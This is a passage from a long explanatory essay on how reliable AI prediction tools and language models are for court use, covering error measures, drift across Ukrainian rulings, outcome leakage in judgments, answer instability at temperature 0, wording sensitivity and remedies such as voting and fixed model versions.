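Error-incoherence is a share, and a share can rise while the thing it measures falls. Here are two invented models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 67% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance than the smaller one, and its total error is less than a third as large. Its error-incoherence is higher only because bias fell faster than variance. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection, using the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. That model would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

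Still, the share is useful for deciding how to check a system. If a judge knew each model's habits well enough to correct every consistent error, the remaining error would be 0.08 for the larger model and 0.10 for the smaller one. Most of the larger model's advantage would then disappear.

Software can reduce variance more easily than a judge can. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would cut the larger model's error in the table from 0.12 to 0.06, but the smaller model's only from 0.40 to 0.325. Averaging works for probabilities or sums of money, but not for draft judgments that reach opposite results.

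The measure also gives odd results when a system is usually right. Some versions treat the most common answer as the model's average. A system that decides the tenant's deposit case correctly in seven runs out of ten then has no bias, so its error-incoherence is 100%, while one that gets the case wrong every time scores 0%. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report that the measure sometimes gives counterintuitive results. When they reanalysed the raw data from Hägele and colleagues, most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend, with larger models more consistent.

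Graham and colleagues think much of models' apparent incoherence comes from questions that are unclear or give the model no reason to prefer one answer. They wrote 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clear-cut answer, sampled each model 20 times per question, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. However, they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and many disputes reach a court because the question is unclear.

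Results are less favourable for longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved noticeably, but reliability improved only a little. An agent that searches case law, opens documents and writes a memo has many more chances to diverge from its previous run than a model that answers one clear question.

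### Experiments that change only the amount of data

Hägele and colleagues varied model size, and Rabanser and colleagues compared products that differ in many ways, so neither study can isolate the effect of more data. A study that did so would have to keep the model the same and change only the number of training examples.

Experiments outside law show that more data can occasionally make a model worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) demonstrates this with one of the simplest methods in statistics. For example, if developers fit a formula with 50 weights to data on 20 defendants, many sets of weights match the data perfectly, and the usual method picks the smallest weights, which limits the damage from flukes. With 50 defendants, usually only one set of weights matches every outcome, including the flukes, and those weights can be very large. With 5,000 defendants, the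 flukes largely cancel out. The error on new cases can therefore rise as the number of defendants approaches 50 and fall again after that, a pattern researchers call double descent.

Neural networks can also do worse with more data. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that, of two medium-sized networks trained for the same large number of passes over their data, the one with less data did better. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) found similar rises and falls in error in networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. The effect is probably a minor concern for courts, because a nine-factor checklist fitted to thousands of defendants has far more data than the amount at which the effect appears. For larger networks, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect is no longer expected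 under common practices such as early stopping, which means ending training when results on separate test data stop improving.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to companies that adapt language models for legal work. It compares versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did 2 to 3% worse on several tests. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

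The saved versions also differed in a training setting, so Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch to remove that difference. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, which did more damage to models trained on more data. A company could switch to a base model that scores higher on every public test and end up with a worse legal assistant after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens with court documents.

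The kind of data can matter as much as the amount. Graham and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on narrow, often deliberately bad examples. One model trained on insecure computer code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself in 20 replies to a question about who it was. For models they fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in ordinary data restored consistency to its original level, though they ran only a few such trials.

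### What the legal experiments measured

No published experiment appears to have varied only the amount of training data on a legal task and measured whether the outputs became more or less stable. The closest studies measured accuracy. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021) trained three systems on datasets of different sizes to predict judgments from the facts of a case, and all three improved steadily with more data. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in models that predict which way jurors lean. These results are evidence against the idea that more legal data generally makes models worse, but they don't show whether the prediction for any one person became more stable.

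Improvement can also be uneven within a task. *Data-Centric Machine Learning in the Legal Domain* (2022) trained software to label sentences in legal decisions by their function. In one collection, the software recognised statements of legal rules better than findings or reasoning, even though it had fewer examples of rules to learn from. The number of documents a developer needs therefore differs between parts of a judgment.

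Other studies enlarged the data and changed the method at the same time. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reviews attempts to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. An early study reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases. Researchers who applied similar methods to larger collections got consistently lower figures, and others then reached up to 82% with neural networks and 11,000 cases. An accuracy figure from a few hundred cases is less trustworthy, so the fall doesn't show that more data harmed the models. The later rise could come from the data, the networks or both.

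The same problem affects the most detailed recent study. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built new scoring formulas from records of about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. Balanced accuracy, the average of a tool's accuracy on people who reoffend and on people who don't, rose from 55% to 70%. Much of that gain came from a different balance of errors. The new formulas missed 17% of reoffenders, compared with 84% for RisCanvi, but wrongly flagged 43% of people who didn't reoffend, compared with 5%.

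Singh and Castillo produced 78 formulas with similar accuracy but quite different weights. Two formulas picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and for nearly 70% of people all 78 gave the same prediction. Predictions differed mostly for people close to the cut-off between high and low risk. This is encouraging because a court can identify borderline scores and treat them with more care. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, so that the prisoner gets the benefit of the doubt. In their test, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend and missed 31% of those who did.

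### Long answers and missing facts

Two papers from July 2026 give reasons to doubt that scale alone will make language models reliable. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that errors accumulate faster within a single answer as models grow. Chakrabarti had models write long factual texts and used an AI system with web search to check each claim. In one set of tests, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 63% of its claims unsupported at the start of an answer, and that rate rose by about 14% by the end. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 11%, but its rate rose by about 153%.

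The title overstates this result. Those figures imply that by the end of an answer, roughly 72% of the small model's claims were unsupported, compared with 28% of the large model's. The larger model was more accurate throughout but lost more of its initial advantage as the answer went on. Chakrabarti also reports that the share of error resembling variance rose from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 49% in the 14-billion-parameter model, although both parts of the error shrank in absolute terms. The table of invented models above shows the same pattern.

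The way errors follow one another is more troubling for anyone reviewing a long memo. In the smallest model, a claim was only 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 1.71. A common way to catch false claims is to sample several answers and check whether their meanings differ, but this signal was about 30% weaker for later errors in a run of unsupported claims than for the first. A judge who checks the opening paragraph and finds it sound could easily trust the rest too much. The tests covered factual writing in English by models with their reasoning mode switched off. They did not cover legal work or answers drawn from documents that the user supplies, though relying on supplied documents would be a more sensible way for a court to use such a model.

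Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a theoretical argument that every task has a ceiling:

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose each side should win half of all deposit disputes. If the case file always determines who should win, the ceiling is 1. If it does so in only half of the disputes, and in the rest both sides remain equally likely to be right, the ceiling is 0.5, and a larger model cannot exceed it.

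Majumdar separates the missing part into information that someone could supply and matters with no determinate answer. In court, the first might be a receipt that nobody filed, and the second might be how severe a sentence should be when reasonable judges differ. Below the ceiling, Majumdar's version of the scaling law implies that performance depends on whichever is scarcer, data or model size, so more rulings would barely improve a model that is too small to learn from them. The derivation rests on assumptions about how tasks are structured, and nobody has tested it on court cases. But the point about missing information is hard to dispute. If the file omits the date the landlord sent the list of damage, a model cannot learn from earlier rulings, however many there are, whether it was day 28 or day 40.

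## Predicting Ukrainian rulings from older rulings

A model can mispredict a ruling even when the case file contains every relevant fact, because it learned from rulings that courts gave under different conditions. Every tool that predicts rulings has this problem to some degree, since it can learn only from past rulings. In May 2026, Volodymyr Ovcharov measured how large the problem can get, using 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008 to 2026.

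### From the text of a case to a predicted outcome

Each training example pairs the text of a case with its outcome. In the Ukrainian data, the court either approved the claim, approved it in part or dismissed it. Software extracted the outcome by searching for set phrases in the part of the decision that contains the court's order.

The simplest way to predict an outcome from text is to count words. A method called TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document, and less weight the more documents contain it. A program then learns, from documents whose outcomes are known, how strongly each word is associated with each outcome. For example, if "receipt" appears mostly in successful claims, it counts in favour of approval.

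Ovcharov mainly tested neural networks, in particular a smaller and a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on text in many languages. Each version converts a case into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts those into a probability for each outcome. XLM-RoBERTa doesn't write text, so it doesn't use the random sampling that makes a chatbot's answers vary, and a trained copy makes essentially the same prediction each time it is given the same case. It can still become less accurate as the cases change.

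### Training on one period and testing on three

Ovcharov divided the decisions into three periods. The first, 2008 to 2013, came before the war with Russia. The second, 2014 to 2021, covers the more limited war, and the third begins with the full-scale invasion in 2022. Ovcharov trained a separate copy of each network on each period and tested every copy on all three.

The results are macro-F1 scores. For each outcome, the F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, with recall, the share of cases with that outcome that the model finds:

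F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Suppose courts approve 60 claims out of 100, dismiss 25 and partly approve 15. A program that always predicts approval is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for approval and zero for the other two outcomes, which gives a macro-F1 of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. In Ovcharov's *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a separate test of language models on Ukrainian law, the most accurate model predicted "granted" almost every time. Its accuracy was 62%, but its macro-F1 was only 23.

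The networks trained on pre-war decisions did much worse on decisions from 2022 on:

| Network trained on 2008–2013 | Score on 2008–2013 | Score on 2022–2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 67.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 |
| Larger | 68.2 | 41.0 | 27.2 |
| Smaller, trained first on Swiss cases | 71.4 | 50.1 | 21.3 |

Random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33, so the larger network had lost most of its advantage over chance. The score for dismissals fell most, by 21.8 points, because martial law created grounds for dismissal that no pre-war decision mentions. Ovcharov writes in a post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, that the ratio of approved to dismissed claims also changed substantially between periods.

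The larger network's score fell further, which Ovcharov attributes to its fitting the peculiarities of its training period more closely. This only weakly supports the worry that bigger models can be less dependable, because the gap between the two networks on the newest cases was 5.9 points, and the smaller network's score on those cases had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between training runs.

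Networks trained on the newest decisions did well on the oldest. Ovcharov thinks this is because legal language accumulates, so recent decisions still contain most of the older concepts. But these networks did better on the old cases than on cases from their own period. In one run, the smaller network scored 69.0 on decisions from 2008 to 2013 and 59.5 on those from 2022 on. The old cases were probably just easier to predict.

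If so, the table overstates how much the models' performance declined with age. A fairer comparison tests models trained on old and recent decisions on the same new cases. The loss is then smaller, but still large for a tool meant to predict future rulings. The smaller network scored 46.9 after training on pre-war decisions and 59.5 after training on recent ones, a difference of 12.6 points instead of 20.3. For the larger network, the difference was about 21 points instead of 27.

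### What retraining and extra data can fix

One remedy is to keep training the same network as new rulings arrive. Ovcharov took networks trained on rulings from 2008 to 2013 and trained them further on the second period, then the third. On the newest decisions, the larger network gained 19.0 points and the smaller one 16.5, and both also improved slightly on the oldest. Networks trained in reverse order lost 12.2 and 14.3 points on the newest decisions, which they had learned first. Each round of training changes the same internal values, and pre-war cases contain nothing that would preserve what a network had learned about martial law.

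The benefit of keeping the old rulings is less clear for a court that only needs predictions about new cases. The larger network scored 60.6 on the newest decisions after training on all three periods in order, and 62.1 after training on the newest period alone. Ovcharov tested the retrained networks on a period after they had learned from other decisions in it, so retraining can help a tool catch up once courts have produced enough new rulings, but not in the first weeks after a new statute. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading prediction models on 31 types of statutory change and found significant limitations in how they responded.

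Training first on Swiss judgments raised the smaller network's scores in every period, by 9.8 points in the middle one, but their drop from the first period to the last grew by a point.

Ovcharov also tested networks trained on MultiLegalPile, a very large collection of legal texts. Their scores fell less over time but started lower. The larger MultiLegalPile network scored 49.2 on pre-war decisions and 40.4 on the newest. The general network did about equally badly on the newest decisions, so the MultiLegalPile network's smaller drop came from its lower starting score. The collection is mostly in English and contains no Ukrainian, so this experiment is weak evidence of how training on a large body of Ukrainian law would affect the results.

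An earlier paper, *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024), separated the effect of the training data's age from that of its amount. It used six tasks based on British and European Union legislation and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It split each set of training documents into an older and a more recent half of equal size, and tested on documents later than both. The recent half gave better results than the older half on all six tasks, and the full set gave better results than either half.

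Whether the recency or the quantity of the training cases mattered more depends on the measure. One task was to identify the human rights that the European Court had found violated. Macro-F1 was 47.7 after training on the older half of the cases, 52.3 with the recent half and 53.3 with all of them. Replacing old cases with recent ones therefore added 4.6 points, while doubling the data by adding the old cases back added only 1.0. With micro-F1, which pools all the predictions before calculating the score, the same two changes added 1.7 and 2.4 points, so quantity mattered more. Scaling laws for language models can't be used to answer such questions, because they describe performance on text similar to the training text.

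Santosh and colleagues also found that retraining in date order improved results on three of the six tasks in their main test but worsened them on the other three, apparently because the models fitted recent documents too closely. Techniques that preserve older knowledge, such as mixing older documents into each new round of training, mostly fixed this.

War and martial law are a more abrupt break than most legal systems face, so the Ukrainian figures are probably near the upper end of the effect drift can have. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine recent language models on decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The models were only 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 on than on those up to 2023. In most of the tasks, though, they had to identify what kind of court or document a text came from, which changes much more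 slowly than the grounds for dismissing a claim.

### Predictions from text written after the ruling

A real forecast can use only information that exists before the ruling. Researchers rarely have claim forms or written arguments, so they train models on published judgments, where the judge describes the facts after deciding who wins. That description can reveal the outcome through phrases such as "claimant failed to", a problem researchers call leakage. A model that learns these phrases will score well in tests but be much less useful to someone deciding whether to sue.

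*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did, and their models were much less accurate than those in the other papers.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much leakage contributes. They collected 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, such as claims for unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. For each, the models received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had written from the published judgment. The best of the simple models worked from 5,000 three-word phrases. Another language model picked out 200 of these that might give away the result, and Watson and colleagues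 then ran the model with and without them:

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test cases | 60.85 |
| The 200 removed from training | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 | 56.07 |

Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 with the same descriptions and summaries. A model using only the 200 phrases therefore outscored the students, but a model that never learned from those phrases did almost as well as the original model.

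Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage. That seems reasonable, although their list of phrases is rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model's classification only 53% of the time. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a type of claim and would also appear in a claim form. Removing the listed phrases probably left other clues to the outcome in the text.

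Ovcharov found a cruder form of leakage in *Multi-Legal-Bench*. One task was to tell Dutch judgments from advisory opinions, and a keyword search was right 96% of the time because the answer was usually printed in the text. After Ovcharov masked the relevant words, one language model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than chance.

The Ukrainian drift study may have the same weakness. TF-IDF, a simple word-counting method, reached an average score of 79.8, well above the networks' 63 to 65. Ovcharov's explanation is that word counting used the full text and could pick up signals such as explicit outcome phrases, whereas the networks read only the first 512 tokens, a few hundred words at most. But if the text states the outcome, the 79.8 measures how well a program can find the outcome rather than forecast it.

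However, a larger companion dataset, Hugging Face's *ua-case-outcome-6m*, leaves the court's reasoning and ruling out of the input to prevent this, according to its description. Either the smaller dataset was different, or some phrases that reveal the outcome also occur in the remaining text. Masking those phrases and rerunning the tests, as Watson and colleagues did, would show how much the results depend on them.

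The older models lost accuracy on newer text with or without leakage, but leakage would change what that loss means. If courts began to phrase their results differently after 2022, part of the loss would reflect new wording rather than new law. The scores in *UA-Legal-Bench* suggest how hard the task is when a model gets only the facts. Ovcharov tested eleven language models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 44. However, the models had to choose among six outcomes and had no special training on Ukrainian rulings.

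### Models of individual judges

The models described so far do not account for differences between judges. *The Judge Variable* tests whether those differences matter, using 18,937 French appeal rulings about which parent a child should live with. French law lists factors that judges may consider but does not rank them, so individual judges have a lot of discretion. The study compares a general model, trained on rulings by many judges, with specialist models, each trained on one judge's past rulings. The best specialist had an F1 score of 92.85, against 82.63 for the general model, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The patterns a specialist learned from one judge did not carry over to other judges.

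As with recent and older cases, a small amount of closely relevant data can be more useful than a large amount of mixed data. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has captured a judge's reasoning. About two thirds of the rulings placed the child with the mother, and a judge who nearly always did so would be easy to predict. The study also used a language model to extract the facts from the judgments, so leakage could have raised the scores.

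*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) avoids that problem by using only material that exists before the US Supreme Court rules: the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. Stiglitz trained a model on about a thousand decisions since 2010 and left out older ones because they might dilute the information recent cases give about the current justices. In the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes, while a website that pools human forecasts got 80% of votes and 76% of outcomes right. The Court hears only 50 to 60 such cases a year, so the model's lead on outcomes amounts to about three cases.

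The model is also well calibrated, so a lawyer can tell from its probabilities which forecasts are close to guesses. Criminal procedure cases were hard to predict. The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, even though the Court usually issues its most controversial rulings that month.

### Whether prediction could freeze the law

According to Stiglitz, accurate forecasts help people follow the law and settle disputes cheaply, but they could also stop the law from developing. Bex and Prakken described how old mistakes would become permanent if judges had to follow a prediction tool. In Stiglitz's account, the law could stop developing even if no judge used such a tool, as long as the people who might bring a case did.

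Suppose courts have always held that a text message does not count as written notice to a landlord. A tenant who gave notice by text has a good argument that this rule is outdated, but a tool trained on past rulings puts her chance of winning at 5%, so she settles. If every tenant in her position does the same, no court can reconsider the rule. The next version of the tool will have no new ruling on the question in its training data, so it will give the same forecast with at least as much confidence. Its measured accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the cases that might have proved it wrong never reached a judge.

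Courts have some influence over how predictable their rulings are because they control much of the data. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, which makes its rulings easier to predict, and that a court could make prediction harder by announcing the judges later. Courts could also issue more unsigned opinions, which would give developers less data on each judge. But the public would find it harder to see how individual judges decide, and a losing party would no longer know which judge wrote the reasons.

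## Asking a language model the same legal question twenty times

The networks that Ovcharov trained on Ukrainian rulings make essentially the same prediction each time they get the same case, but a language model that writes out an answer may not. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found an element of chance in how leading language models answer hard legal questions, even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. They therefore recall the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child custody dispute by tossing a coin and whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench.

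### Five hundred hard questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme started with decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, where judges typically hear cases in panels of three. They kept only cases with one dissent, because a 2–1 split suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. They dropped very short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, very long ones, and lawsuits based on state law, which varies from state to state.

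OpenAI's model o1 then condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. Its instructions were to make both sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. The 500 questions average 665 words, and each asks which of two parties should win.

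Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature to 0 and adjusted every other available setting to reduce variation. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not name the same winner in all 20 runs.

| Model | Questions on which it changed sides | Answers that matched the real ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
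| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable if the model switches sides in even one of 20 runs, so these percentages overstate the risk to any one litigant. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were nearly unanimous on many of their unstable questions. If a model splits 19 to 1, two people with identical cases will get different results only about 10% of the time. But 20 runs also miss some instability, because a model that gives its rarer answer in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of giving the same answer 20 times in a row.

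Claude 3.5 changed sides on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but matched the real rulings about equally often, so a model's stability did not indicate its accuracy. The three models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three changed sides on only 24 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. A court therefore can't rely on one list of risky questions for all models and would have to test the model it uses.

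### Two opposite answers, both sound

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had named different winners for the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from run to run. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary to serve the state's interest. In some runs the models found that the restriction met this standard, and in others that it did not.

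The disagreement between runs is less surprising given that each side's argument had already persuaded at least one appeal judge. But it reveals a gap in human review, because a judge who receives one draft can check its facts, citations and logic, find nothing wrong, and never learn that another run would have produced an equally sound draft for the other side.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

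At temperature 0, an answer can still change if rounding reverses the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. The rounded sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

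Hydari and Iqbal point out that rounding is only part of the explanation, since the same sums in the same order always round the same way. The order usually changes with the size of the batch in which the server handles the request. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest hardware differences between servers as another possible cause, but they could not confirm which cause applied to their three models because the companies don't disclose how they run them.

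*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips and batch sizes and found that changing them had negligible effects on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant effects on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If a landlord plainly missed a deadline, one answer should have nearly all the probability. In a split appeal, "necessary" and "excessive" may be almost equally likely. The three models also reasoned step by step before answering, so each answer contained many points where a near-tie could change the direction of the reasoning.

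Special software can produce identical output regardless of the batch, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has drawbacks. A court that runs its own model could choose to accept them, but a court that uses a commercial chatbot depends on the company to make that choice.

### How stable newer models are

The three models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on all 500 questions, but smaller tests suggest that stability has improved.

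Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 split decisions, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection and the rest from England and Wales and from Ireland. With only the facts and the legal question in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92%. The least consistent model, a small one, did so in 71%. These are percentages of runs, so they can't be compared directly with the 10.6% to 50.4% above, which are percentages of questions. At these rates, two people with identical cases would get different results at most about 6% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

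Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked language models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They sent each of 30 such questions 12 times in identical form. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on one question and GPT-5.6 Terra on six. Most of these questions are probably easier than an appeal that divided the judges.

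*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that two human judges made the same decision in similar bail cases only about 50 to 60% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between defendants, since the cases were not identical. Even so, the recent models look more consistent than the judges. But lawyers can notice that one judge is stricter than another because rulings name the judge, while they cannot tell from a single model answer whether the next run would differ.

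### When only the wording changes

American judges often ask what a word in a contract or statute means to ordinary people, and some have put that question to chatbots. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, asked them what "landscaping" means in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that these models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads.

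*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min et al., 2025) tested that reasoning on 138 invented insurance disputes. An earlier study had collected about 30 people's answers per dispute on whether the policy covered the loss. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. The simplest question asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", offered options A and B, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Anyone who thinks the policyholder is covered should answer yes to the simplest question and no when asked whether they disagree that the policyholder is covered.

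The judgment stayed the same in all nine forms for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For example, when the statement changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the share of disputes in which the answers favoured coverage shifted by 44 and 46 percentage points in two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the simplest form, whatever the policy's terms.

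The figure of 9 is a harsh summary. Some forms of the question are confusing for people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Four of the nine forms produced two thirds of the deviating answers, but without those four, the models were still unanimous only a third of the time. The test also used the first word of each answer, which gave the models no room to reason. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 disputes.

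GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the simplest question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered (R² = 0.60). They predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates its accuracy somewhat, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off. GPT-4 disagreed with most people in a dispute where a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

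Most of the 15 models had little training beyond pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of raw text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relies on that stage. If training on enough text taught a model what ordinary people mean by "landscaping", its answer should not depend on whether "yes" or "no" comes first. The researchers suspect that models repeat what people write about words, as in dictionaries and online language forums, which differs from how people use those words. Larger models matched people better, but their answers were still unreliable.

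Later training can take a model further from ordinary usage. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the examples used in this training come from a small group of people or from other models. It traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

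Rewording affects newer models less. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust but still diverged from people's judgments. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions as a calm or distressed layperson might ask them, and found that the effect on three leading models ranged from almost none to significant.

The order of the parties can also matter. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides and their arguments, the winner changed in 18% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with the worst model. They attribute these changes mainly to the order rather than to random variation. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would change its answer at most about 6% of the time if the same prompt were repeated, but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where repetition alone could account for the whole 11%.

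Kruse (2026) is more optimistic about ordinary meaning. Kruse had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a survey about words such as "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. The paper proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt. Locking the prompt would stop lawyers from trying different wordings until one gives the answer they want, but whoever writes it could still influence the result.

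### What voting, fixed versions and logs can do

Suppose a model favours the tenant in 70% of runs on a close dispute over a deposit. Two tenants with identical cases get different results if the first wins and the second loses, or the other way round:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The court could instead run the model five times for each tenant and take the majority. The tenant then wins if at least three runs favour her:

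10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

The chance of different results falls to 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%. With 21 runs it would be about 5%. Voting helps least where the model is most evenly split: if it favours the tenant in 55% of runs, voting over five runs reduces the chance of different results only from 49.5% to 48%.

If the law is actually on the landlord's side, voting raises the chance of a wrong result from 70% for a single run to 84% for the majority of five. Voting, like averaging, doesn't correct a consistent error. In Zhang and colleagues' test of identical requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash got five of the 30 contract questions wrong all 12 times, so no vote could have corrected them. Taking the majority of three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for each of the four systems. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that voting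 can also fail to remove a model's preference for whichever option comes first.

Fixing the software version prevents an update from changing the answers between a trial and an appeal. Curl and colleagues warn that companies can alter their models at any time, and mention an xAI employee who changed the instructions for the company's chatbot without permission. But a fixed version's answers can still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0, and the model gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of them. A fixed version may also be withdrawn. Gemini 3 Pro went out of service before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to switch to its successor. Similarly, the version used at trial could no longer be available when a court hears an appeal a year later.

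A log of every prompt, setting, version and answer would preserve what the judge saw and reveal repeated attempts, though it would not affect whether the answer is right. With the model that favours the tenant in 70% of runs, a landlord's lawyer who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer for the landlord, and could submit only that one.

### Showing the judge the split

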